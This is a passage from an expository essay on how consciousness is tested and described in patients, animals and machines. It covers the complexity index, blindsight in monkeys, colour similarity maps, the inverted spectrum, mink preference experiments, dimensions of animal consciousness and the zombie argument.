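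Casarotto, Comanducci, Rosanova and colleagues (2016) then tested the index on 150 people, who were either healthy or brain-injured but able to communicate. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions without error. However, they had chosen the cut-off to fit these people. Even if it had been fixed in advance, 150 cases without an error would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 2%. They had a better check in 38 minimally conscious patients whose data were not used to set the cut-off. The index classified 36 of them as conscious, a sensitivity of 94.7%.

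The index can also do better than older measures. In *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index*, Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues studied minimally conscious patients. Some had slow brain waves of a kind that usually suggests unconsciousness, but the index indicated a capacity for consciousness in every patient. Where the two measures disagreed, the patients' behaviour, though fleeting, supported the index.

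### Awareness that does not show

Casarotto and colleagues also tested 43 patients in a vegetative state, and nine scored above the cut-off. Counting these nine as false positives would assume that the bedside diagnosis was right, which the index was meant to check. The researchers concluded that such patients may retain a capacity for consciousness that they cannot show in behaviour.

One way to check the index is to see which patients later recover. Negro and Mudrik, in *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases*, describe it as outstandingly good at predicting recovery. This supports its use in hospitals, but it does not show that the patients were conscious when they were tested. A brain might be healthy enough to recover consciousness without having recovered it yet.

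In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues put a young woman in a vegetative state into a brain scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking through her house. Each request produced activity in the brain areas that healthy volunteers use for the same task, and the activity continued until they told her to rest. Bayne and colleagues call the reasoning behind this test redeployment. Doctors already accept that a patient who squeezes a hand on request is aware, so they have similar grounds for accepting that a patient who follows a request in imagination is aware. This reasoning does not explain why following requests shows awareness, but few people doubt that it does in humans.

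In 2010 another patient used the two kinds of imagery to answer yes-or-no questions about his family, and most of his answers were right. This was close to a verbal report, but given through a scanner instead of by voice.

Passing such a test is much more informative than failing it. In a 2024 study by Yelena Bodien and colleagues, 60 of 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands passed a brain test of this kind. But only 43 of the 112 patients who visibly followed commands passed, so the test missed most of the patients known to be able to follow them. Some of those it missed may have been asleep or tired, or have found the task too hard.

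### Report as the standard

All these methods ultimately depend on people who can say what they experience. Joseph LeDoux, who studies defensive circuits, thinks this is unavoidable. People's bodies may react to a threatening picture flashed too briefly to notice, even though they say they saw nothing and felt no fear. Researchers can compare the reaction with what the person says and find that it occurred without awareness. They can observe the same kind of reaction in a rat, but they have no report to compare it with.

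*A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study consciousness the way we do today* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes how the psychologist Larry Weiskrantz used reports to study blindsight. After each guess about an object, his patients pressed what he called commentary keys to report whether they had seen anything. Without the keys, nobody could have told their accurate guesses from ordinary seeing.

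Reports can be wrong too. When doctors keep the muscle relaxant out of a patient's forearm during general anaesthesia, some patients squeeze a hand if asked and remember nothing afterwards. If they were conscious, their later report that they experienced nothing is false. This matters for the complexity index, because some of the people used to calibrate it were classed as unconscious partly for reporting no experience on waking. People may also say they saw nothing when they saw something faintly and were unsure. Browning and Veit quote the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine, who argues that researchers have no clear way to tell when such errors occur, because they have no other access to experience to compare the reports with.

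Some researchers have tried to do without reports. *A new no-report paradigm reveals that face cells encode both consciously perceived and suppressed stimuli* describes an experiment in which viewers were shown a face to one eye and an object to the other, which makes people see one picture for a while and then the other. Each picture contained a small spot that kept jumping, and viewers followed the spot in whichever picture they were seeing, so the experimenters could infer from eye movements which picture that was. But they checked the method against reports, by having six people also press buttons to show what they saw. The eye movements matched the reports 93% of the time on average. After this check, the experimenters used the method on two monkeys that had never learned to report anything.

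Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, conclude that every empirical test of consciousness ultimately relies on behavioural reports. These reports can still be wrong. Thermometry started from the feeling of warm and cold, yet people learned to correct that feeling. So far, though, no test of consciousness has been trusted over a clear report from a healthy, attentive person.

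### Blindsight in monkeys

Weiskrantz had begun with monkeys, and in the 1960s he removed the primary visual cortex of a rhesus monkey called Helen, who then seemed to be blind. His student Nicholas Humphrey recalls in *Phenomenal consciousness* that he sat and played with her while Weiskrantz was away. It took Helen no more than a week to start reaching for a little light when it flashed. By the end of seven years, she could run around a room full of obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor, but she couldn't tell anyone whether she saw them.

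In 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig tested monkeys that had lost the visual cortex on one side. The monkeys could touch the place where a light had appeared, even on their blind side. Cowey and Stoerig then gave them a task in which they could also press a panel that meant "no light". When a light appeared on the blind side, they usually pressed that panel. *Informative Cues Facilitate Saccadic Localization in Blindsight Monkeys* describes the monkeys as behaving "as if they were unaware of the stimuli".

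The monkeys might simply have been cautious about answering "yes". Signal detection theory can separate caution from poor sensitivity. If H is the proportion of lights to which a monkey answers "yes" and F is the proportion of blank trials to which it does so, its sensitivity is:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A monkey that answers "yes" to 50% of the lights and 10% of the blanks has a d′ of about 1.3. A more cautious monkey that answers "yes" to 23% of the lights and 2.2% of the blanks has the same d′, so caution does not lower the score.

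In *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, Yoshida and Isa (2015) tested two macaques with this measure, using identical lights in both tasks. On the damaged side, the macaques were more sensitive when choosing where a light was than when indicating whether there was one. On the healthy side, very faint lights produced no such difference, so a weak signal alone does not seem to explain the difference on the damaged side.

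Other behaviour is consistent with this. In *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys*, macaques searched for a hidden area by moving their eyes, and a visual cue showed them when they had found it. When the cue appeared on the healthy side, they stopped searching. When it appeared on the damaged side, they learned from it but kept searching, as if they were less sure they had succeeded.

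*Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque* notes that a monkey still cannot explicitly deny having seen a light. Pressing the "no light" panel might show only that signals from the damaged side do not reach the system that controls that choice. When people lose this route, they also lose visual experience. Macaque brains are similar enough to ours that the same is probably true of them, if they have visual experience at all. Someone who doubts that they do can still describe the whole experiment in terms of two nonconscious pathways, which is Browning and Veit's indicator validity problem again.

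### Macaques and crows

Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues looked for a task in which conscious and unconscious perception have opposite effects (*Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys*, 2021). Macaques earned a reward by looking at a circle that appeared on the left or right of a screen. Just before the circle, a square appeared on the opposite side. When the square lasted 400 milliseconds, the macaques learned to look to the other side of the screen and found the circle faster. When it lasted only 17 milliseconds, it drew their attention to the wrong side and slowed them down. People showed the same pattern, and reported seeing the 400-millisecond squares but not the 17-millisecond ones.

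The reversal is the best feature of this experiment. If a briefly shown square were only a weaker version of one shown for longer, it should have helped the macaques less, or not at all, but it hindered them. They therefore seem to process the squares in two different ways. Ben-Haim and colleagues conclude that macaques have both nonconscious processing and visual awareness like that of humans.

Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, objects that this argument is circular. The researchers used human reports to show that the task distinguishes conscious from unconscious perception, then assumed that animals that respond like humans have the same experience. In Gutfreund's view, the data fit equally well with the possibility that a conspicuous square enters the macaque's working memory and overrides a reflex without any awareness.

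The researchers had independent evidence about people, and the inference from people to macaques is an ordinary argument from analogy, so "circular" seems too strong. Two explanations can also fit the same data without being equally probable. But the experiment cannot show that the analogy holds. We can learn something from it about which macaque perceptions are likely to be conscious, but we learn less if we doubt that macaques are conscious at all.

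In 2020, the neuroscientist Andreas Nieder and colleagues showed crows a light so faint that the birds sometimes missed it. On some trials, they showed no light. After a delay, a coloured cue indicated how to report that there had been a light and how to report that there had not. The crows could not plan a movement during the delay because they did not yet know which one they would need. Even so, the activity of certain neurons predicted whether a crow would respond as if it had seen a light, including when it was wrong. Nieder and colleagues called this activity a neural correlate of sensory consciousness.

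Gutfreund replies that the crows made decisions and did not report experiences. Any animal that has to choose using unclear evidence must represent its choice somehow in its nervous system, so the same reasoning would imply that almost every active animal is conscious. The training is also a problem, because a crow that gets food for being right about the light has a reason to use all the information it has, whether or not it is conscious of that information. People with blindsight also do well when an experimenter asks them to guess, but they would be wrong to report that they had seen something.

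Nieder's delay and coloured cue rule out the simplest alternative, that the neurons were only preparing a movement. To treat the crows' choices more like reports, researchers would need evidence that crows can also use visual information that is not reflected in their "yes" or "no" response. The blindsight experiments provide such evidence for macaques.

### Looking for results that cluster

No test for consciousness can show by itself that it is reliable, so Bayne and colleagues propose improving tests by comparing their results. They assume, at least provisionally, that consciousness is a natural kind, a category like gold whose members share an underlying nature. People first identified gold by its colour, weight and softness, and later discovered that these go together because of the structure of its atoms. They could then explain why some yellow metals are not gold.

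Researchers would begin with healthy adults, who can report their experiences, and find out which tests agree with those reports and with one another. They would then give the same tests to a similar group, such as unresponsive patients, and see whether the tests still agree with one another. If one test no longer fits with the others, researchers should trust it less in that group, and perhaps in healthy adults too. They would start with the revised set of tests when studying a group less similar to healthy adults. At each stage, they would also look for a mechanism that explains why the results agree.

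This approach gives everyday judgements about what is conscious a limited role. Rejecting several tests because a houseplant passed them would raise the same problem as rejecting tests because worms pass them. Negro and Mudrik suggest relying on everyday judgements only when they are beyond reasonable doubt, such as the judgement that healthy adults are conscious and shoes are not.

Researchers could also use a theory of consciousness to decide which tests to trust, but Bayne and colleagues count at least 22 theories that researchers take seriously. Most of these describe human brains and do not specify what would count as the same mechanism in a bee. Theories also need testing, and testing a theory with measures trusted only because of that theory is circular. Looking for clusters lets researchers gradually correct theories and tests against each other, as they did with temperature.

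Critics doubt that consciousness is a natural kind, or a single one. Test results might form two clusters, one linked to wakefulness and the other to attention, and the tests alone would not show which, if either, corresponded to experience. Experience might also depend on different mechanisms in different animals. An approach that starts with healthy humans would then be good at finding human-like experience but might miss an octopus's. Bayne and colleagues accept that this worry is serious, but reply that any investigation has to start with cases people agree about, and that there is not yet evidence of more than one kind.

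In *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, Brown, Paul and Birch accept the strategy but would begin with a wide range of animals. Only a few tests suit unresponsive patients, whereas researchers can give animals dozens, on learning, planning, confidence, sleep and trade-offs. They can also compare many species at different ages. With more tests and species, they would have a better chance of seeing which results occur together. Brown and colleagues also find it odd that Bayne and colleagues list the complexity index as potentially applicable to artificial intelligence but not to birds.

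Extending the tests to animals would produce more data, but only humans can report their experience. Clustering shows that the tests have something in common, but in animals that might be intelligence or flexible memory rather than consciousness. Brown and colleagues answer that the same doubt applies to patients, since the complexity index might track wakefulness rather than experience. The dream report counts against wakefulness, but researchers could get it only because the sleeper was human. It therefore seems best to study people to find out what a cluster means and animals to find out how widely it occurs.

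*Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures* applies measures like the index to networks of neurons growing in a dish, which cannot report whether they are conscious. Such measures can show how complex the networks' activity is, but the cut-off of 0.31 came from people who could say whether they had been conscious, so it has no established meaning for these networks.

### Tests that a machine could pass

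Fluent conversation no longer looks like one of the best possible signs of a mind. Klatzmann and Doerig observe that AI systems now arguably pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, although researchers broadly agree that these systems are not conscious. Language models learn from text by people who describe their feelings, so they would probably produce similar descriptions whether or not they felt anything. Such descriptions therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1 as a marker of consciousness in these models. They remain good evidence in people, who do not learn to describe feelings only by reading about them. Bayne and colleagues similarly argue that following commands may be a highly specific test in humans but not in machines.

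Tests that do not involve language can have the same weakness. In 2024, experts on animal and artificial consciousness, including Bayne, Birch, Nieder and Tye, met in Kathmandu and held a straw poll on which single test gives the most compelling evidence of consciousness in a non-human. Hedonic place preference won. In this test, an animal returns to a place where it has received a drug such as cocaine. Zebrafish do this, and because cocaine meets no nutritional need, the natural explanation is that they like how it feels.

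Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, argue that a fairly simple program they are developing would pass this test. The program controls an agent that has to keep three separate needs within safe limits in a virtual world. The agent has to infer its own condition from limited sensory signals. The paper predicts that if signals that used to mean a need was being met started to appear in a place that did not meet it, the agent would keep going back there. It reports no trial of this prediction.

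Solms and colleagues wanted experts to agree on a test in advance, so that nobody could change the standard after a machine had passed. But they conclude that passing would not prove that a machine has feelings, because a machine with a faulty sensor and no feelings could also pass. For them, how the agent produces the behaviour matters more. They think an agent that has to act on uncertain inferences about several different needs may plausibly be said to feel something.

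In 2016, Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argued that insects probably have experience, based on how their brains work. They thought that basic experience in vertebrates depends on midbrain structures that combine information about the body and its surroundings into a single model, and they argued that parts of the insect brain do the same job. A program written to imitate an insect's behaviour would not pass a test based on this argument unless it also worked in the same way.

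A test that looks at mechanisms is harder to pass by imitation, but researchers still have to know which mechanisms produce experience. Barron and Klein's argument depends on a disputed claim about the vertebrate midbrain, and Solms's argument depends on a theory of feeling that many researchers reject. Evidence for either would have to come largely from people, because they can report what happens to their experience when a mechanism changes.

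If Solms's agent passed, the zebrafish evidence would be somewhat weaker, because the result would show that a simple mechanism can produce the behaviour. The evidence would still have some value, because engineers can design the agent to pass a known test, whereas zebrafish did not evolve to pass one. Zebrafish also share with humans a distant ancestor and some of the brain circuits on which cocaine acts.

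## How precisely an animal's experience can be described

Zebrafish return to the place where they received cocaine, which suggests that they like it. Even if they do, we would still not know how liking it feels to a fish. The best-known discussion of this problem is about bats.

### Nagel's bat

In *What is it like to be a bat?*, Nagel (1974) assumes that bats have experience, because they are mammals and there is no more doubt about them than about mice or whales. Most bats perceive the world mainly by echolocation. They emit high-pitched shrieks and use the echoes to judge the distance, size and motion of objects. None of our senses works like this, so Nagel sees no reason to think that echolocation feels like anything we can experience or imagine.

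People can only imagine things using what they have experienced. Nagel says he can picture having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day, but he learns from this only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for a bat. He can form what he calls a schematic conception of the bat's experience, in which sonar is a kind of three-dimensional forward perception and bats feel some version of pain, fear, hunger and lust. He thinks each of these also has a specific character that he can't conceive. His inability to conceive it doesn't show that it doesn't exist. Martians who could not imagine human experience might infer that it has no specific character, and we know that they would be wrong.

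Nagel's main conclusion is that describing a bat's experience objectively, without the bat's point of view, takes us further from the experience. This is because how the experience seems to the bat is what we want to describe. People usually understand other things better as they rely less on how those things appear from their own point of view. A Martian with no eyesight could understand lightning, for example, because there is more to lightning than how it looks. Nagel leaves open whether experience is physical, but concludes that nobody yet understands how it could be.

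In a footnote, Thomas Nagel allowed that we might know something of what it is like to be a bat, though many readers have taken him to mean that we can know nothing about it. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and he thought that someone who knew what this was like might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's sonar is like. Such understanding comes in degrees and is only partial even between two people.

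The philosopher Kathleen Akins replied to Nagel in 1993 that the details of how a bat's brain processes echoes may have surprising consequences for what its experience could be like. They might show, for example, that a bat does not represent the world as made up of separate, lasting objects. If so, anyone who imagines a bat "seeing" moths and branches by sound is wrong about much more than the finer qualities of its experience. Her argument is a good reason not to decide in advance what science will leave out, but it doesn't show that science will leave out nothing, and Nagel could accept most of it.

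Nagel had asked for research of this sort. He ended his paper by proposing an "objective phenomenology", a set of concepts that would describe experiences, at least in part, to creatures that could never have them. One could start by trying to explain to a person blind from birth what it is like to see. Comparisons such as "red is like the sound of a trumpet" would not help much, but Nagel thought the structure of perception might be easier to convey. In a later commentary, *Objective bat phenomenology*, he says that biologists' discoveries about bats since then are exactly what he had in mind.

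### Making a map from similarity judgements

Orange looks more like red than like blue, and a person blind from birth can learn this as easily as anyone else. Psychologists collect many similarity judgements of this kind and turn them into a map, on which orange would be nearer to red than to blue. According to *Estimating the perceived dimension of psychophysical stimuli using triplet accuracy*, a popular idea is that perceived similarities correspond to distances in a coordinate system in the perceiver's mind.

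Imagine that someone rates how different four colours look, from 0 (the same) to 7 (as different as possible). These ratings are invented:

| | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| **Yellow** | | 3 | 5 |
| **Green** | | | 4 |

Put red anywhere on a sheet of paper and yellow 4 cm away. The colours can't all lie on one line. If they did, green, which is 3 from yellow, would have to be either 7 or 1 from red, but its rating is 5. Off the line, there are two points that are 5 cm from red and 3 cm from yellow, one on each side, and it doesn't matter which one we choose for green. Only one point is then the right distance from all three for blue. The four colours form a rectangle with sides of 3 and 4 and diagonals of 5:

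```
blue ----- 4 ----- green
 |                   |
 3                   3
 |                   |
red ------ 4 ----- yellow
```

The map needed two dimensions. Real ratings never fit a map perfectly, so multidimensional scaling uses a computer program to look for the arrangement whose distances come closest to the ratings. In *The Rapid Synthesis of Integral Stimuli*, people rated pairs drawn from eight coloured stimuli, and the program fitted a two-dimensional map. For six of the eight, the map agreed well with the Munsell system, a standard way of arranging colours.

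Animals can't rate how similar two colours look, but researchers can use their mistakes to map similarity. If a trained monkey often mistakes one colour for another, the two belong close together on the map, and the sensitivity measure d′ from the blindsight experiments can serve as the distance between them. The map shows what the animal can tell apart, but it is a map of experience only if the animal consciously perceives the differences.

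### Matching colour maps without colour names

When psychologists compare two people's maps, they normally assume that the red point on one corresponds to the red point on the other, which is part of what they want to find out. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) removed the color names and tried to match the maps by their shapes alone.

They recruited 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who were colour-blind, most of them probably red-green colour-blind, and used 93 colours. That makes 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself, and no participant rated more than 162 of them. Kawakita and colleagues therefore pooled the ratings of 128 people at a time to make each map. They then looked for the matching between two maps that made this sum as small as possible:

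Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² × Γᵢₖ × Γⱼₗ

Dᵢⱼ is the distance between colours i and j on the first map, and D′ₖₗ is the distance between colours k and l on the second. Γᵢₖ is how strongly the matching pairs i with k. The sum is small if the distances between colours on one map are similar to the distances between their partners on the other. The search can get stuck on a poor answer, so the researchers ran it 200 times from different starting points and kept the result with the least mismatch. They looked at the names only after this, to see how many colours were paired with their counterparts.

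They repeated this for 20 random pairs of groups. The averages were:

| Groups compared | Right colour ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

An ordinary comparison would not have shown the contrast in the third row. In one pairing of a typical map with a colour-blind one, the distances had a correlation of 0.66, which suggests the maps were fairly similar. But reds and greens were close together on the colour-blind map and far apart on the typical one, which seems to have been enough to prevent a match.

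The study compared groups, and individuals can differ from the average of 128 people. Masafumi Oizumi, one of the researchers, says in the University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025) that they could not draw any conclusions about individual differences. The researchers estimate that matching two individuals reliably would require more than 4,000 judgements from each person.

They also say that matching maps are necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. The best illustration is their own earlier paper, *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues, 2023). They gave the language model GPT-4 the same 93 colours, written as the six-character codes that web designers use, and asked it how similar the colours were. Its map matched that of people with typical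 vision for 91.4% of the colours, compared with 11.8% for an older model, GPT-3.5. This doesn't show that GPT-4 sees colours, because it could have learned the similarities from human writing.

*Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026) suggests that such maps could reveal more about tastes and smells than about colours. People already know a good deal about which colours look alike, but less about how tastes and smells relate to one another.

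### Maps of what animals see

There is already a partial map of a bee's colours, made without any ratings, though it leaves open what it is like to see them. *Randomly weighted receptor inputs can explain the large diversity of colour-coding neurons* describes a model of 5,500 colour-sensitive neurons in a bee's brain. The distance between two lights is how differently these neurons respond to them. The model predicts that two blues will generally be further apart than two yellows whose wavelengths differ by the same amount. This agrees with experiments in which real bees were better at telling blues apart.

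Researchers can also make a map directly from recordings of brain cells. *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex* uses the responses of 300 cells in one set of patches in the visual cortex and 181 in the areas between them. The researchers placed colours that produced similar patterns of firing close together, then compared the result with a standard human colour space. The map shows how similarly the cells respond to different colours. Treating it as a map of the monkey's experience requires assuming that the experience follows the activity of these cells and not of others.

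Macaques encode colour in the same way as humans. If this encoding determined how colours look, macaques should group colours roughly as people do. Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, found no categories that their monkeys shared, though one monkey had a category of its own. They infer that shared colour categories depend on something other than the encoding, such as language.

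This also casts some doubt on older work with other animals. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* describes an experiment in which pigeons learned to match colours to one of three samples and then had to match new colours. The hues at which they switched between samples hardly changed when the experimenters trained them on different colours, which looked like evidence of fixed categories. But when Garside and colleagues gave people their own test, the categories they found did not match those from a worldwide survey of colour words. Perhaps the tests measure slightly different things. It therefore seems too early to say how closely a monkey's experience of colour resembles ours, even though its eyes work in much the same way.

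### The inverted spectrum

In the rectangle example, a second person might experience colours with red and green swapped, and yellow and blue swapped, relative to the first. The first person rates red and yellow as 4 apart. When the second person looks at the same two colours, they have the experiences that the first has of green and blue, which are also 4 apart. The table shows that all their other ratings agree too. Because their ratings match and both have learned to call tomatoes "red", nothing they say about similarity could reveal the swap.

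Philosophers call this the inverted spectrum, and Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, traces a version of it to John Locke. The map allows us to state the problem exactly. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two experiences, and let f be any rule that replaces each experience with another. If

d(f(x), f(y)) = d(x, y)

for every x and y, then no similarity judgement can distinguish someone with the original experiences from someone with the replacements. Schlick, as described earlier, would have said that in that case there was no difference between them.

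The usual reply is that real colours, unlike the rectangle, are not symmetrical. Most people find a strong yellow closer to white than a strong blue is. Someone who saw yellow and blue swapped, but white unchanged, would say the opposite. Dark yellow also looks brown or olive, while dark blue still looks blue.

Kawakita and colleagues' results support this reply. Their method could not have chosen between the original and the swapped version of the rectangle, because both fit perfectly. If real colour maps had such a symmetry, at least some of the 20 comparisons between typical groups should have produced swapped matches. All 20 matched far more colours correctly than chance would predict, and usually put a colour's true counterpart among the top few candidates.

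That is strong evidence against an undetectable reshuffling of the colours that people have. But someone might have a different set of qualities, none of which anyone else has experienced, with the same distances between them. Asymmetry can't rule this out, because the new set would have the same asymmetries. Allen similarly argues that if I see red differently from you, I must see every other colour differently too, even if the overall structure is the same.

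Some philosophers answer that a colour experience is nothing more than its relations to other experiences, so a complete map would leave nothing out. On this view, the supposedly new qualities would just be the old ones. GPT-4's map is a problem for this view, but its defenders can reply that the points on a map have to be experiences. The view is harder to accept for pain, since it implies that the hurtfulness of pain consists only in how pain compares with itches, tickles and everything else. For bats, too, the replacement possibility matters most. Someone with a perfect map of a bat's sonar would know which echoes seem alike to the bat and how many dimensions they vary along, but might still have no idea how any of them sounds to the bat, or whether it experiences them as sounds at all.

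### What a mink will pay for a swim

A map of colours doesn't show what an animal likes. Researchers find that out by making the animal choose between things or work for them. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (Birch, Schnell and Clayton, 2020) describes rats that could drink a sugar solution if they entered a cold chamber. The rats put up with more cold when the solution was sweeter, so they must have had some way to compare the value of a taste with that of a temperature.

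Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001) used this approach in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* to find out what farmed mink lack. Wild mink swim and dive for prey, but farmed mink live in small wire cages. Supporters of fur farming pointed out that the animals were healthy and bred well, and that after seventy generations in captivity they might no longer miss the water.

The experimenters housed 16 mink separately, each with an ordinary farm cage and seven extra compartments. One compartment had a pool of water 20 cm deep. The others contained a raised platform, a second nest, toys, a tunnel, a changing selection of objects such as traffic cones, or nothing. A mink had to push through a door to enter each compartment. The experimenters increased the weight on the doors each week, from zero to 1.25 kg, and counted the visits.

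They measured the value of each compartment in four ways. The first was the heaviest door a mink would push, and the second was the total effort it put into visits. The third was price elasticity, which here means how sharply visits fall as the door gets heavier. If doubling the weight cuts visits from 20 to 10, the elasticity is −1. If it cuts them only to 18, the elasticity is about −0.15, and the animal evidently cares more about getting in. The fourth was consumer surplus, the area under a graph of visits against door weight. Economists use consumer surplus to estimate how much people value something beyond what they pay for it. The pool ranked first on all four measures.

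The experimenters then denied 14 of the mink access to one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine. *The welfare of fur-farmed mink* reports that cortisol rose by an average of 33.8% without the pool and 50.0% without food, but did not rise when the mink lost access to the second nest or the empty compartment. The difference between the rises for the pool and food was not significant, but with only 14 animals that doesn't show that losing the pool was as bad as going hungry. Mink that became more active without the pool also tended to have larger rises, so some of the increase may have come from moving about more.

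So a mink values the pool more than a tunnel or a traffic cone, but it is less clear what the mink values about the pool. Vinke, Hansen and colleagues devote a review, *To swim or not to swim*, to this question.

### From effort to strength of feeling

Treating an animal's effort as a measure of its feelings takes further assumptions. *Using economic techniques*, an abstract about four years of work with mink, states the main one, which is that feelings serve to motivate behaviour in other animals as they do in people. If so, what animals prefer will reveal what gives them pleasure. This is plausible, for the reasons William James gave, but it is possible to want something without enjoying it. A person addicted to a drug may go to great lengths to get it and say that they no longer enjoy it. A mink that pushed hard to reach the pool might likewise have felt a strong urge without getting much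 pleasure from the swim.

Opening a door of a given weight must also be equally demanding each time. A 1.25 kg door is harder to open for a small mink than for a large one, and harder at the end of a tiring day. Researchers can correct for size and strength, but not so easily for how unpleasant an animal finds the effort. Animals may also choose badly. If a mink can't foresee how an option will make it feel later, its choices show at most how it feels about the options when it chooses.

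Even if all of this could be sorted out, choices would reveal only relative strength. Suppose that a mink pushes the door whenever the pool is worth more to it than the effort costs:

v(pool) > c(door)

A second mink might feel every pleasure and discomfort ten times as strongly. Both sides of the inequality would then be ten times as large, so the second mink would push exactly the same doors as the first. No experiment that relies only on choice could tell them apart, just as no similarity rating could reveal the swapped colours. The mink experiment can therefore support the claim that swimming matters more to a mink than a second nest does. But it can't show whether a mink deprived of water suffers more than a hen deprived of a perch, unless researchers assume that the strongest feelings of minks and hens are about equally strong, or find another way to compare their feelings.

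### Profiles in place of a single scale

Comparing species is difficult for another reason as well. People often talk as if some animals were simply more conscious than others. Doctors use a scale of this kind for patients, with coma at one end and full wakefulness at the other, and it is tempting to place birds, fish, octopuses and bees along a similar line. Birch and colleagues think that this would be a mistake, and that it barely makes sense to ask whether a human is more conscious than an octopus. They propose describing each species along five dimensions:

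| Dimension | What varies | One way to study it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | How much detail the animal consciously perceives with a given sense | Find the smallest differences it can learn to respond to |
| Evaluative richness | How finely good and bad feelings vary | Offer trade-offs, such as sugar against cold |
| Unity | Whether its experiences at one time belong to a single point of view | Train it using one eye and test it using the other |
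| Temporality | How far its experience joins up over time | Test whether it plans for needs it does not have yet |
| Selfhood | How far it is aware of itself as distinct from the world | See whether it notices a mark on its own body in a mirror |

An elephant probably has richer experiences of smell than a human and less detailed experiences of sight, so even perceptual richness needs a separate score for each sense. Vision alone has at least three components: how much an animal takes in at once, how small a difference it notices, and how well it sorts what it sees into kinds. One species may take in more at once than another but be worse at noticing small differences.

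A single scale would have to combine these scores, and the order of the species would depend on how much weight each score received. If one species scored 8 for perception and 3 for temporality, and another scored 5 for both, the first would be ahead by 11 to 10 with equal weights. Counting temporality double would put the second ahead by 15 to 14.

Unity is the strangest of the five. Birds have no corpus callosum, and pigeons that learn something with part of one eye's visual field often can't use it with the other eye. Birch and colleagues ask whether a bird could be two subjects who cooperate closely, and whether an octopus, whose arms act with some independence, could have as many as nine points of view. They don't think current evidence settles either question. If a bird were two subjects, the question of what it is like to be that bird would have no single answer.

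Researchers do not agree that five is the right number of dimensions. *All animals are conscious in their own way* describes a rival scheme by Dung and Albert Newen, which has ten dimensions and separates strong indicators of consciousness from weak ones. Birch and colleagues admit that they chose their dimensions partly for convenience, since a list of every interesting difference would be endless. They also accept that two dimensions may be correlated, as long as they are distinct.

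A more serious difficulty is that most of the tests measure abilities rather than experience. A scrub-jay that stores food where it will need it tomorrow is planning, but it might plan without imagining tomorrow. Birch and colleagues suggest looking at timing. People take about as long to imagine walking across a room as they do to walk across it. If an animal's mental rehearsal of an action also took about as long as the action, that would be better evidence that it was imagining the experience.

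The profiles are still rough. Birch and colleagues describe their profiles of elephants, cephalopods and the crow family as conjectures. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* applies the scheme to the crow family in more detail and concludes that these birds stand out for temporality, even compared with humans, but does not assign precise scores. There is very little research on what crows can smell, so nobody can yet fill in that part of their profile.

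## Doubts that evidence may be unable to remove

Biologists may yet find out what crows can smell, but several arguments suggest that some doubts about animals' experience would remain even if biologists knew every fact about their bodies, brains and behaviour. The best known is about philosophical zombies, imaginary beings built exactly like conscious ones but with no experience.

### Odds that never move

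*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) describes a zombie that puts its hand on a hot stove, yells "ouch" and pulls the hand away without feeling pain. The philosopher David Chalmers made zombies famous in the 1990s, though he doesn't think there are any. He argued that they are possible because the idea of one contains no contradiction, and concluded that physical facts alone do not guarantee experience.

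Let F be the hypothesis that a crab feels pain. Let Z be the hypothesis that it is a zombie, with exactly the body, brain and behaviour it would have if F were true. Any observation E, whether from a dissection or from another experiment with acid, is then equally probable on both hypotheses:

P(E | F) / P(E | Z) = 1

If an observation is equally likely whether or not feeling is present, Bayes' rule leaves the odds unchanged. Someone who starts at 9 to 1 in favour of feeling will still be at 9 to 1 after a thousand such observations.

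The experiments are still useful, because there is a more ordinary way for a crab to feel nothing. It might work differently from a crab that feels, perhaps like the simple control system that could explain the hermit crabs' behaviour. Suppose someone starts with the probabilities below, and then gets evidence that is 27 times as likely if the crab feels pain or is a zombie as it is if the crab works differently:

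| Hypothesis | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The crab feels pain | 18% | 78% |
| The crab is a zombie | 2% | 9% |
| The crab works differently and feels nothing | 80% | 13% |

The evidence makes it much more likely that the crab feels pain, but it makes the zombie hypothesis more likely by the same factor. Further evidence could bring the last row close to zero, but the probability that the crab feels pain could never exceed 18 / (18 + 2), or 90%. This limit depends on the prior probability of zombies. If that were one in a million instead of 2%, the limit would be so close to 100% that it wouldn't matter.

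### Simplicity and the prior

Other sceptical hypotheses also have a likelihood ratio of 1. Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1921 that the world could have sprung into existence five minutes ago, with fossils and with people who seem to remember a past. No observation could count against this, yet historians ignore it. If historians are right to ignore it, the zombie hypothesis does not deserve to be taken seriously just because no evidence could refute it.

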